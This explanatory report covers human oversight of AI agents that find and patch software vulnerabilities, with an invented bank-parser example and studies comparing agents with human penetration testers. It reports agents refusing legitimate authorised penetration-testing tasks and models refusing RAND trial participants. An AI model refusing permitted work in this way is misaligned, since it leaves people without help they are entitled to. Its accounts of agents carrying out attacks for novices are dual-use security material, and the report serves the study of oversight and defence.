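# Human oversight of automated vulnerability discovery and patching in security-sensitive sectors

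## What automated vulnerability discovery and patching is, and where people check it

Automated vulnerability discovery and patching is the use of software to find security flaws in other software, write changes that remove them and sometimes install those changes. For decades, engineers have used tools that scan a program's source code for suspicious patterns or feed the program malformed input until it crashes. In the last few years, large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have begun to operate those tools. A model in this role is called an *agent*. It plans and takes actions with software tools over many steps, using the result of each step to choose the next.

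A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break its security. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern an international catalogue of these flaws, describe the harm as being to confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that someone reads what they should not, changes what they should not, or stops the system from working. An *exploit* is a working method of attacking a vulnerability, and a *patch* is a change to the software meant to remove the vulnerability.

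People have traditionally made the decisions at every step of this work, but the growing number of findings makes that harder. New model capabilities have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with over 100 contributors from 13 countries. A team that used to read every report has to choose which ones to read when it receives eleven times as many.

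### One flaw, six stages

An invented flaw illustrates the stages. A bank receives payment instructions as electronic messages, and a component called a parser splits each message into fields. One field holds a short note to the payee, preceded by the note's length. The parser reserves 140 bytes of memory for the note, then copies in as many bytes as the stated length, without checking that they fit. If a sender gives the length as 4,000, the parser writes 3,860 bytes past the end of the reserved space, overwriting whatever the program keeps there. The mildest result is a crash that stops payments, and the worst is that an attacker uses the extra bytes to run commands on the bank's machine.

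Suppose also that the parser comes from a third-party open-source library that several banks use. The library has a *maintainer*, a person who is responsible for it and accepts or rejects changes to it.

The first stage is *search*. Traditionally, an analyst has decided which parts of a large body of code to examine, which tools to use and what the output means. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) point out that fuzzers, which feed malformed input to a program, and static analysers, which scan code without running it, both take considerable expertise to configure, run and interpret. An agent can now do much of this. In CSET's account, it analyses a library, writes the test code that connects the library to a fuzzer, runs the fuzzer, reads the results and adjusts its next attempt. The missing length check is a good target for such a system,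 because most flaws discovered each year are variants of known patterns and this pattern is among the oldest. The search produces *candidate findings*, which are suspected vulnerabilities that nobody has checked yet. It cannot guarantee that no vulnerabilities remain, because no algorithm can settle questions of this kind for every possible program.

*Confirmation* demonstrates that the suspected flaw is real, usually with a *proof of vulnerability*, an input or script that triggers the flaw. Here it would be a message with 4,000 in the length field, which would crash the parser. A proof of vulnerability need not be a full exploit that takes over the machine, which is much harder than crashing the parser. Analysts have traditionally built the proof by hand and judged what it proves. That judgment can be hard because it depends on the rest of the system. If another part of the bank's system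 already discards any message with an overlong note, an outsider can never reach the flaw, and a crash in the laboratory does not show that the bank is exposed to outside attack.

At the third stage, *triage*, someone checks whether the finding is real, how severe it is and whether it is already known. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue exists to help with the last check. A CVE ID is a unique label for one specific vulnerability, and a *CVE record* is its published description. Authorised organisations, often the software's own supplier, assign the IDs. The CVE Program expects them to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, how much harm the flaw could do, and whether two reports concern one flaw or two. The main test for separate flaws is whether a developer could fix each independently. An organisation that still cannot decide after a good-faith effort should err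 on the side of assigning an ID. If the bank had written the parser for its own use and never released it, the flaw would ordinarily get no CVE ID, because the CVE Program advises against IDs for products that were never publicly available. Counts of CVE records therefore leave out most flaws in a bank's in-house code.

Triage usually also yields a *severity score*, commonly on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score reflects factors such as how an attacker reaches the flaw, what access the attack requires and what damage it does. Snyk, a company that sells vulnerability-scanning tools, says its analysts determine the CVSS rating for each entry, whether an exploit is known and whether a fix exists. The score describes the flaw in general, so someone at the bank has to consider whether the bank runs the parser on an internet-facing machine or on a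 test server. Some triage is now automated too. According to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), participants at a July 2026 meeting thought that AI can help triage keep up with volume but that human verification remains important, and that maintainers with few resources are already absorbing a lot of extra work.

Meanwhile, an attacker may be looking at the same code. A *zero-day* attack targets a vulnerability that the defenders do not yet know about. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) warn in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that risk usually rises once a flaw is public, because attackers become more likely to develop exploits for it.

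*Patch writing* comes next. The right patch for the parser is perhaps two lines that compare the length figure with the reserved space and refuse the message if the note does not fit. A bad patch can be just as short, such as a filter that blocks only messages with exactly 4,000 in the length field. It would defeat the demonstration but let 3,999 through. CSET uses the phrase "patch the exploit" for this mistake of breaking one route of attack and leaving the root cause in place. A different patch might shorten the note to 140 bytes and process the message. That would protect the memory, but an invoice number at the end of the note would be lost, and the payee could not match the payment to the bill. Whether to refuse the message or shorten the note depends on how payments ought to work, which can't be decided from the code alone. Traditionally, the maintainer has made that decision and also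 decided whether to accept the patch at all.

In *testing*, someone runs the proof of vulnerability against the changed parser, then runs the library's existing tests. A *plausible patch* passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. A *correct patch* removes the vulnerability and preserves the intended behaviour. The two can differ by a single character. If the rule is "140 or less" but the programmer writes "less than 140", the parser will reject valid notes of exactly 140 bytes. This is a *regression*, something that worked before a change and fails after it, and it will go unnoticed unless a test includes a 140-byte note. Reviewers have traditionally decided how much testing is enough. An agent can also attack the patched code. If it fails to break in, that is evidence that the patch works, but CSET's researchers caution that it does not prove the code is secure and that people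 may still have to verify the fix.

The maintainer's new version does not protect the bank until *installation*. Souppaya and Scarfone break this stage into smaller steps: confirming that the patch is genuine and untampered with, distributing it, installing it, restarting whatever needs restarting, verifying that it took effect, and monitoring in case someone removes it or restores an old copy. The bank's staff have traditionally decided when and whether to install a patch, usually through *change management*, an organisation's formal procedure for scheduling, approving and recording changes to its systems. They may test the patch on a copy of the payment system first, or wait for a scheduled outage. They may also choose a *staged rollout*, installing the change on a few machines first and extending it to others only if those keep working properly, and prepare a *rollback*, a return to the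 state before the change. They take these precautions because an installation can silently alter existing security settings and so open a new hole while closing the old one.

### True positive rate and recall

Two numbers describe how well a search has gone. Suppose the library contains 20 vulnerabilities. An agent reports 50 candidate findings, analysts check all of them, and 15 turn out to be real and distinct. The *true positive rate* is the share of checked findings that prove real, here 15 out of 50, or 30%. *Recall* is the share of the library's vulnerabilities that the search found, here 15 out of 20, or 75%.

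Now suppose a more cautious agent reports only 5 findings, all of them real. Its true positive rate is 100% and its recall is 25%. The maintainer will much prefer the second agent, which wastes nobody's afternoon, and the library will be worse off for it, with 15 flaws still in place. (The vocabulary is a trap for anyone with statistical training. Organisations that report vulnerabilities use "true positive rate" for what statisticians call precision, while in statistics the same phrase is another name for recall.)

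Human checking can raise the true positive rate but not the recall. If analysts discard the first agent's 35 false findings, the true positive rate of what reaches the maintainer rises to 100%. They cannot raise the recall because they see only what the agent reported, and they lower it if they discard a real finding by mistake.

Recall is also much harder to measure, because nobody knows how many flaws real software contains. Test organisers therefore plant flaws and count how many the systems find. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the best systems found 37% of the planted flaws at the 2024 semifinals and 86% a year later, according to HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*. Recall on naturally occurring flaws could be higher or lower.

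### Three forms of oversight

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines human oversight as the ways people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. For vulnerability work, it helps to sort these by when the person gets involved.

Under *prior approval*, the system acts only after a person agrees. The parser patch waits in a queue until the bank's change manager signs it off. Under *supervision with veto*, the system acts unless a person stops it. For example, it notifies staff that it will install the patch at two on Sunday morning, and they have until then to object. Under *after-the-fact audit*, the system installs the patch without waiting for anyone, and people later check all or a sample of its actions.

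The distinction goes back at least to the ten-level scale of automation that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reproduces. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human. Audit requires more than level 7, because someone must also read the notice and check the work. Writers on AI often use "human in the loop" for prior approval and "human on the loop" for supervision with veto, but the meanings of both phrases vary.

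Each form of oversight can exist without giving people real control. A veto does little for people who do not know what they are supervising. Shneiderman's example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers left an automatic flight-control system out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Audit assumes that someone can still undo the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking a person about an irreversible action after the agent has taken it as "notification rather than control". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats the number of prior-approval requests as an unsolved problem, because too many make approval mechanical and too few mean that some arrive after the irreversible step.

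An organisation can use different forms of oversight at different points in the chain. The bank could audit the search, where a mistake wastes some computing time, and still require approval before installation. It can also limit the delay that approval causes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that when one action is on hold, the agent should carry on with everything that does not depend on it, so a patch awaiting a signature would not hold up the search for the next flaw. Shneiderman rejects the assumption behind the 1978 scale, that more automation must mean less human control. He thinks good design can provide a lot of both. An example would be a system that installs every patch itself but shows staff clearly what it is doing and lets them reverse it in a minute.

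### What makes a sector security-sensitive

Four features make the same missing length check more serious in a bank than in a video game, where it would be a nuisance. A sector that has several of these features counts as *security-sensitive* for deciding how much oversight this work needs.

One feature is the size of the possible loss and whether anyone can reverse it. Some large losses are reversible. Shneiderman recalls the flash crashes in which high-speed trading algorithms lost billions of dollars within minutes, and adds that market managers with adequate records of the trades can often repair the damage. Nobody can repair an injury to a patient in the same way. Another feature is confidential data, whose exposure is nearly irreversible. A law firm can restore deleted client files from a backup, but it can't restore their confidentiality after a stranger has read them.

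The third feature is that some systems cannot easily stop. A payment network, a power station or a hospital ward may have no convenient moment for a restart, and Souppaya and Scarfone mention equipment that its owner can restart only during a monthly maintenance outage. The fourth feature is a legal duty to control changes. In highly regulated sectors, equipment that affects human safety may need extensive testing and certification before an update, and an owner who installs the update early may void the warranty. Sometimes an organisation must use encryption components that have passed official validation, so it has to keep the flawed version in service until the repaired one passes.

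### The two errors

Oversight has to balance two kinds of error. The first is *acting on a wrong output*, as when a maintainer spends a day on a false finding or the bank installs the patch that rejects every payment with a full-length note. The second is *acting too late*, as when the correct patch waits for approval while an attacker works out how to use the flaw. A human check can catch the first kind of error, but it takes time, which makes the second more likely.

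Souppaya and Scarfone describe the same tension in ordinary patching, long before agents wrote patches. Installing a patch quickly leaves attackers less time but raises the risk of disruption. Testing it first lowers that risk but gives attackers more time, takes up staff time and may still miss the problem. They think many organisations are too cautious because an outage after a patch seems self-inflicted, while a break-in seems like somebody else's fault. They respond that organisations can largely control disruption from patching but have little control over disruption from an attack. This argument is strong for a bank that can test a patch, install it on a few machines first and quickly remove it. It is weaker where a restart endangers a patient or the patch cannot be removed. Whether patching too soon or too late does more harm depends on the system and on how quickly attackers move.

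## How automated systems find and confirm vulnerabilities

Automated systems can search for vulnerabilities by analyzing a program's code, by observing the program as it runs, or by doing both. Every method in common use can find the missing length check in the bank's parser, so this flaw is a convenient example for comparing them.

### Methods of search

A *static analyser* examines a program's code without running it. It marks where outside data enters the program, such as the field that gives the note's length, and follows that data to see whether it reaches a risky operation, such as a copy into a fixed block of memory, without being checked. In the parser, the length reaches such a copy unchecked, so the analyser prints a warning with the file and line. This method can cover a whole codebase and gives the same answer every time, but it relies on approximations. It may warn even if another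 component already discards overlong notes, and it will miss any kind of flaw for which nobody has written a rule.

*Fuzzing* needs a running program and a *harness*, the test code that feeds input to the part being tested. The fuzzer takes valid payment messages, flips bits, repeats fields, inserts extreme numbers and runs the parser on each altered message, often thousands of times a second. Most modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each message reaches. When a message reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. Eventually one of the altered messages has a length field above 140 and triggers the flaw.

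Random changes rarely work when a program requires an exact value. If the parser reads the note only when the message opens with one particular four-byte code, a random four-byte value will match about once in 4.3 billion attempts (2³²). *Symbolic execution* avoids this guessing by treating the bytes of the message as unknowns, following a path through the program and collecting the condition at each branch. Here the conditions would be "code = the required value" and "length > 140". A solver then looks for a message that satisfies both. There can be too many paths to explore, since 30 independent yes-or-no branches give 2³⁰ paths, or more than a billion. A common compromise, *concolic execution*, runs the program on a real message and solves only for branches close to the path that message took.

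*Language-model agents* work more like a human analyst, who reads the code, suspects a flaw and tests for it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic runs such a search with Mythos Preview, a model it first released only to selected partners. The researchers put the program and its source code in a sealed environment with no internet connection and ask the model to rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that parses data from the internet gets a 5, as the payment parser presumably would.

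They then start a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest-rated, and essentially ask it to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code, forms a hypothesis and runs the program to test it, adding debugging code if needed. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with steps to reproduce it. The researchers give this report to another copy of the model and ask whether the flaw is real and interesting, which removes valid but trivial findings.

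One flaw they found, in the video-processing library FFmpeg, shows how reading code can catch what fuzzing misses. Researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg for years. Its code numbered the slices of each video frame and also used the number 65,535 to mark "no slice here". In a frame with enough slices, a slice number would reach 65,535, and the program would confuse the two and write outside its memory. Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so random alteration was very unlikely to produce such a frame, and the flaw survived for 16 years. An analyst or agent who reads the code and notices that a slice number can equal the marker knows to build a frame with enough slices to trigger the flaw.

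The search still depends partly on luck. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. These produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash the machine. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

Agents also make mistakes that a static analyser would not. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), written for Google's security consultancy Mandiant, gives the example of a value that enters a program on line 10 and goes through a safety check on line 500. A model reading a long file can lose track of the check and report a flaw that isn't there. Very large codebases make this worse, because the model has to read them in pieces.

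### How current systems combine the methods

Each method has different weaknesses, so current systems use several. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the seven systems in the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, where they worked on C and Java programs for about 143 hours without human help. Most teams ran fuzzers and language-model agents side by side and passed results between them. An agent's failed attempt to trigger a flaw was often nearly right, so it made a good starting input for the fuzzer. The agent, in turn, concentrated on code the fuzzer had not been able to reach. Three teams, mainly from universities, also put work into advanced techniques such as concolic execution.

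To see what the seven systems added, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the same programs three times, for up to six hours each time. The fuzzers found 34 of 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had planted. They found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, a language that prevents most memory errors by design. Together, the seven systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers had missed. Some of these needed a well-formed PDF or spreadsheet as input, and others lay behind a compression step that random changes to the input would have broken.

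Language models were probably the main reason the systems found those 22. Nearly every system included ordinary fuzzing, and one team that added only language models to it found several of the flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. However, in 15 of the 22 cases the task was to examine a recent change to the code, which showed roughly where to look. The bank's analysts would have the same advantage when checking an update to the parser, but not when searching the whole library for the first time.

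Two of the flaws that both the fuzzers and the seven systems missed required input that had been encrypted or put through a similar scrambling of bits. The models kept calculating this transformation incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues think agents need a separate tool to check such steps.

### Confirming a memory error

A memory error can go unnoticed. If a parser writes a 141-byte note into a 140-byte block of memory, the extra byte may land on memory that nothing else is using, and the parser will keep running normally. Testers therefore build a version of the program with a *sanitizer*, extra code that halts the program as soon as it does something illegal, such as writing outside its reserved memory. The best-known sanitizer, AddressSanitizer, tracks which memory the program may use and puts a forbidden strip on either side of each reserved block.

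To confirm the flaw in the parser, a tester would first send a message with a 140-byte note, which the parser processes normally. When the tester sends one with a 141-byte note, the last byte falls in the forbidden strip, and the sanitizer halts the program and prints the line of code responsible. The test requires no knowledge of payments, and anyone with the message can repeat it and get the same result.

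Automated checks can provide strong evidence that a suspected flaw is real. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 suspected flaws they sent to the Firefox browser's developers proved real, which they attribute to this kind of check. They say they concentrated on memory errors partly because these are so easy to verify. The first real-world vulnerability that Google Project Zero (2024) announced from its agent Big Sleep was also a memory error, in the database engine SQLite. The most impressive published results therefore come disproportionately from flaws that a machine can verify, and a bank should not expect the same reliability when an agent examines its approval rules.

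A test that reports no error does not prove that a finding is false. One flaw in the AI Cyber Challenge was an arithmetic overflow, which AddressSanitizer does not detect, and only one of the seven systems used the sanitizer that does. Another flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once discarded valid proofs. Someone therefore has to choose the right sanitizer and decide how many times to run each input.

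### When no mechanical check exists

Suppose the bank requires a second employee to approve any payment above £10,000, but the software checks the amount only when a clerk creates the payment. A clerk enters £9,000, which needs no approval, and then changes it to £90,000 before the payment leaves. The software stores the new amount correctly, accesses no forbidden memory and sends the money without the second employee's approval.

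An agent could carry out these steps on a test system and show that £90,000 went out with only one person involved, but that would not show that this is a vulnerability. The bank may let clerks correct amounts because a separate system holds every large payment for review at the end of the day. If there is no such system, a dishonest clerk could steal a lot of money. The payment software is identical in both cases, so somebody has to know how the bank meant its controls to work.

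Carlini and colleagues define a *logic bug* as a gap between what the code does and what its specification or security model requires. They acknowledge that they lack the near-perfect confirmation for these bugs that they have for memory errors. Czarniak describes two ways an agent can go wrong without such confirmation. If an attack fails, the agent can't reliably tell whether the flaw doesn't exist or the attack was badly made. If the attack crashes an unrelated background process, the agent may mistake the crash for success.

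Czarniak argues that the agent can't simply rely on the bank's policies, because company documents are often out of date, incomplete or contradictory, and agents struggle to resolve the conflicts. An old manual might put the approval limit at £5,000, for instance. Mandiant sells human-led security reviews, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But CSET's researchers, who sell no such service, also list complex business logic as difficult for automated tools to handle.

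Carlini and colleagues are more optimistic. They say Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does, and give the example of a login function, which is meant to admit only authorised users. They report finding several flaws that let users make themselves administrators. They give no details that outsiders could check, because none of the web-application flaws they had disclosed had been patched yet.

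Both views can be right, because some rules are much more widely known than others. Everyone knows that a login page should keep strangers out, and a model will have read thousands of examples, but only the bank knows who may approve a £90,000 payment. Many cases fall in between. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* lists, among other flaws, a program that left login sessions open after a user changed their password. Most security engineers would object, since people often change a password because someone else has learned it. But nothing crashes, and a designer could have left the sessions open on purpose to spare users from logging in again.

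Cryptographic flaws can also go unnoticed because they produce no error message. Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, that would let an attacker forge the certificate a website uses to prove its identity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the attacker could then run a fake bank website that looked legitimate. Public standards set out which certificates are valid, so an expert can judge a demonstration of this flaw without knowing anything about a particular company. Other cryptographic weaknesses are harder to demonstrate. A key made with too little randomness looks much like a good one, so a reviewer has to examine how the program produced it.

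### Turning a rule into a check

Once someone has stated a rule, a machine can often test whether software follows it. The bank's engineers could add code that halts the test version of the payment software whenever a payment above £10,000 goes out without two employees having approved the final amount. A fuzzer or an agent could then look for a sequence of steps that triggers the halt. The added code would in effect be a sanitizer for the bank's approval rule. Some teams in the AI Cyber Challenge did something similar for Java. Dangerous flaws in Java often involve misuse of powerful functions rather than memory errors, and these teams extended their sanitizers to catch more of them.

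The rule must be worded carefully. If the engineers left out "final", two employees could approve a payment of £11,000, a clerk could raise it to £90,000, and the program would not halt. Writing the rule takes someone who understands both the business and how people might get round it. Human judgment matters most where no mechanical check exists, partly because people can use it to create one, so that person's time is better spent writing such rules than rereading a memory error that a sanitizer has already confirmed.

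### What the makers leave to people

Anthropic automates the search and has people check the results. Its staff or an outside security firm reproduces each finding, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes the report to the maintainer. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues said that contractors checked every report before it went out, and that the company might eventually have to relax this rule but would announce any change. By late May, Anthropic was sending some findings to maintainers without this check, at the maintainers' request.

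Google described a similar division of work for Big Sleep. A spokesperson quoted in Dataconomy's *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (2025) said the agent found and reproduced each flaw by itself, but that a human expert was involved before Google reported it.

Some of the checking before that point can be automated too. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's delivery network, describes a procedure in which one agent looks for each class of attack and others try to disprove its findings. A fresh agent then checks every remaining finding against the source code. This should catch careless errors, such as a safety check that the first agent overlooked. It helps less with the £90,000 payment, because the agents can't apply the bank's rule unless somebody has supplied it.

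OpenAI's Codex Security, launched in March 2026, first writes a *threat model*, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as a long plain-language account of how a program works and where it may be vulnerable. The bank's staff can edit this document before the search begins, and could add the two-person rule. The system then examines changes to the code, tries to reproduce likely flaws in an isolated environment and proposes patches, which OpenAI says reviewers can inspect before anyone formally submits them. OpenAI says the system tests findings this way "where possible", which matters for a flaw that depends on other systems, because the test environment may not include them. OpenAI also recommends keeping conventional static analysis.

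In Mandiant's own discovery system, human experts approve the threat model before the search and reproduce suspected exploits afterwards, according to Okoone's *AI code review gains credibility from expert constraints*. Reproducing exploits can only remove false findings, but reviewing the threat model can also raise recall, because an agent whose threat model includes a two-person rule may find a flaw that it would otherwise have treated as normal behaviour.

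## Machines and human analysts tested on the same targets

The flaws that Anthropic and Google have announced show that agents can find real vulnerabilities, but not whether a human analyst given the same target and the same number of hours would have found more. Answering that requires testing people and machines on the same systems, which a few researchers have done.

### The ARTEMIS study

The trial closest to ordinary professional work was a *penetration test*, in which a network's owner lets testers attack it to find its weaknesses. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues recruited ten professionals to test a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, with no planted flaws. Each tester received $2,000, a student-level account and a computer loaded with standard attack tools, and worked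 for about ten hours over four days.

The researchers also ran six existing agents on the network and a new one of their own, ARTEMIS. A supervisor model in ARTEMIS keeps a list of tasks and starts other agents to carry them out. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. The researchers ran ARTEMIS in two configurations, one using OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout and the other using several companies' models as supervisor and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the remaining agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

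Each valid finding earned 1 to 8 points for severity, plus points for difficulty. The researchers rated how hard each flaw was to detect (D) and to exploit (E). Testers earned D + E difficulty points for exploiting a flaw and D − 0.2E for only verifying it. For example, some remote-management consoles still accepted the factory password, a critical flaw rated 3 on both scales. Exploiting it earned 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points, and only verifying it earned 3 − 0.6 + 8 = 10.4.

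The mixed-model ARTEMIS came second with 95.2 points, behind one professional with 111.4 and ahead of the other nine. Of its 11 submissions, 9 were valid (82%). The GPT-5 configuration came seventh, with 6 of its 11 submissions valid (55%). Of the six existing agents, two refused the task, one stalled before finding anything, and the best of the rest outscored only two people. The professionals made 71 submissions, of which 69 were valid (97%), one was a false finding and one was a duplicate.

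Lin and colleagues put the cost of ARTEMIS as low as $18 an hour, against about $60 for a professional on an average US salary. However, the $18 figure is for the GPT-5 configuration that came seventh. The configuration that came second cost $59 an hour, or about $66 per valid finding over ten hours. At $60 an hour, the average participant would have cost $87 per valid finding, and each of the two who found most would have cost $46. These figures exclude supervision. A researcher watched every agent throughout and could stop it, and the university's IT staff monitored the network. Neither saw an agent do anything unsafe or out of bounds, but a full-time supervisor at a professional's rate would raise the cost of the second-place configuration to about $132 per valid finding.

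### What each side missed

Eight of the ten professionals found a web page that gave anyone control of a Windows computer. The flaw was critical and rated 1, the easiest score, for both detection and exploitation. ARTEMIS missed it because it works through typed commands and struggled with the graphical page. It looked up known flaws in the product and reported only two minor misconfigurations. The same weakness produced false findings. When ARTEMIS tried a factory password on some devices, it received the web code for "OK" and reported a successful login. In fact, the devices had sent it back to the login page, which a person with a browser would have seen at once.

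Working from the command line gave ARTEMIS an advantage on one old management console. Its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not load the page, and the professionals gave up. ARTEMIS set a command-line tool to ignore the problem and got in.

ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once by running up to eight agents in parallel. When a scan found something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately sent an agent to investigate. One of the strongest professionals noticed a vulnerable directory server, decided to come back to it later and never did. But the best professionals often used a first break-in to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and look elsewhere.

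Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 configuration hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. With hints, it found each flaw at least once. It found one in the mail server under the three most detailed levels of hint but not the two vaguest, and one in a login page only under the most detailed. They conclude that ARTEMIS has more trouble recognising where a flaw might be than exploiting it. They tried each level only once, so luck may explain some of the pattern, but the results are some evidence that people can raise recall by directing a search before it starts.

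### How far the result generalises

The mixed-model ARTEMIS's second place depends partly on the scoring. One professional had 13 valid findings and the highest severity total but finished fourth, apparently because they verified most of the flaws without exploiting them. A bank that wanted a list of flaws to repair might well prefer that professional's report to ARTEMIS's. ARTEMIS would still have ranked near the top under other scoring methods, coming second on severity alone and third on either difficulty or the number of valid findings.

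The comparison rests on one run against ten people on one network. The winner had also studied the network from outside before receiving a test machine, which favours the human side. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because the researchers designed a second version of ARTEMIS after comparing its approach with a strong participant's. If the scored runs used that version, ARTEMIS had some help from a person who had already searched this network.

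The test conditions were also unusual. Most penetration tests last one or two weeks. In this one, the IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The models date from 2025, and Lin and colleagues expected newer ones to handle graphical interfaces better.

Since the network's total number of flaws is unknown, the study can only set an upper limit on the share that each tester found. The professionals found 49 distinct flaws between them, so the 9 from ARTEMIS are at most 18% of the total, and the 13 from each of the two most productive people are at most 27%. The true shares are probably lower, because most of the 49 were found by only one or two people each, and so little overlap usually means that many flaws remain undiscovered. This is a reason for a bank to use both human and automated testers.

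### Contests with planted flaws

Most other comparisons come from capture-the-flag contests. The organisers plant a flaw in each task and hide a secret string, the *flag*, behind it. A team scores by submitting the string. Contests therefore measure something like recall on planted flaws. They provide little evidence about the share of reported flaws that are real, because the flag shows whether an attack worked and nobody has to investigate a false report.

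An agent's success in contests may not carry over to a live network. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) is a set of 40 contest tasks that researchers often use to test agents. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the Cybench tasks it tried, and a simpler agent called CyAgent solved nearly as many, 45.9%. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and CyAgent scored 19.4.

Companies that sell security products or training ran several of the best-known contests. One of these, NeuroGrid, was run by the training company Hack The Box and had 36 tasks. An analysis of the results compared 958 human teams with 120 teams that used AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 73% of the AI teams solved at least one task, compared with 46% of the human teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' rate overall but only 1.69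 times among the top 5% of teams, and the best human team solved more tasks than the best AI team.

The teams chose their own category, so some of this gap may reflect who entered each one. More than half the human teams that attempted a task solved none, which suggests that many entered casually, whereas setting up an agent takes some commitment. It is also unclear how much people helped the AI teams. These teams worked with human oversight, but *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), an account by one entrant, describes only starting the agents, watching for them to stop and encouraging them to try something new. Those agents captured 38 of 45 flags and came fifth. Hack The Box, which has a commercial interest in teaching people to direct agents and validate their output, concludes that the benefits depend on people with those skills.

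*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper from the company Alias Robotics about its own agent, goes further and calls this type of contest a solved game. The agent won the top prize at NeuroGrid, but only AI teams competed for that prize. Its results against human teams were good but less conclusive. It finished 21st out of 163 teams in one event and 21st out of 635 in another. In a student contest described in *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026), an agent narrowly beat every human team, 215 points to 205.

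The security company XBOW gave five professionals 40 hours on a set of web tasks and says its system matched the best of them. *Agentic AI Pentesting vs Human Pentesting Comparison in 2026*, from another vendor, FireCompass, reports that the best tester solved 85% of the 104 tasks and none of the others solved more than 59%. Whether a machine outperforms a human therefore depends a good deal on which professional it is compared with.

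Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* describes a trial in which two security companies, Wiz and Irregular, used ten web tasks modelled on real break-ins. An experienced tester solved all ten, and three 2025 models each solved the same nine, at an expected cost of less than $10 per success. On three of these tasks, the models succeeded in only 30% to 60% of runs, so a single run can be misleading. The models solved fewer tasks when given the whole domain to search instead of one website at a time, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

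Wiz also describes a real incident in which an agent spent an hour and about 500 tool calls looking for the way an attacker had got in, and failed. A person then found it in about five minutes, but had the advantage of having watched the agent fail. The agent had been given about five web addresses from a search that tried 60,000 possible names, and it kept attacking those addresses, although it could have run a wider search itself. The person ran a new search with 350,000 names, which turned up an administration page with a default password.

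### Analysts with and without AI

None of these trials isolates how much an AI assistant helps a person. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial for the research organisation RAND, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. They asked 157 people of varying skill, none of them expert attackers, to carry out three multi-step attacks, and gave half of them access to AI models from 2025. On the easiest attack, access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds. Most of the estimated effects were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The models refused requests from half of the people with access, which slowed them down.

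A few months later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same tasks to Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic, running the newer Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each task in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A person gave it simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. Not every run started from scratch, because one model built on progress that another had left on the target. Even so, almost all the people given eight hours and a chatbot had failed at the harder tasks. The models had improved in the meantime, but the agent also ran the commands itself instead of advising a person who had to run them.

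A university contest shows the same difference with models from a single period. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave a chat assistant to 41 entrants, mostly undergraduates, and separately ran 12 combinations of agent software and model on the same 17 new tasks. The best agent solved 12 tasks, enough for second place, at a cost of $96.32. The entrants often gave the assistant too little context. Many handed over whole tasks, and the less experienced ones repeated questions in the hope of a better answer. The agents wrote their own prompts and avoided this problem. All 41 entrants had the assistant, so the study can't show how they would have done without it.

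The best agent's developers then returned to the five tasks it had failed and guided it through them. It solved two more, which would have put it first. In one of these, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a program that needed a screen on a machine without one. A person told it to read the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and suggested that it examine more of the program. The developers knew which tasks had failed, and a second unaided attempt might also have solved some of them, though probably not the one with the blocked file. The results support letting the agent work alone and having a person step in when it gets stuck, provided that the person knows enough to see why.

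### Comparisons on code review

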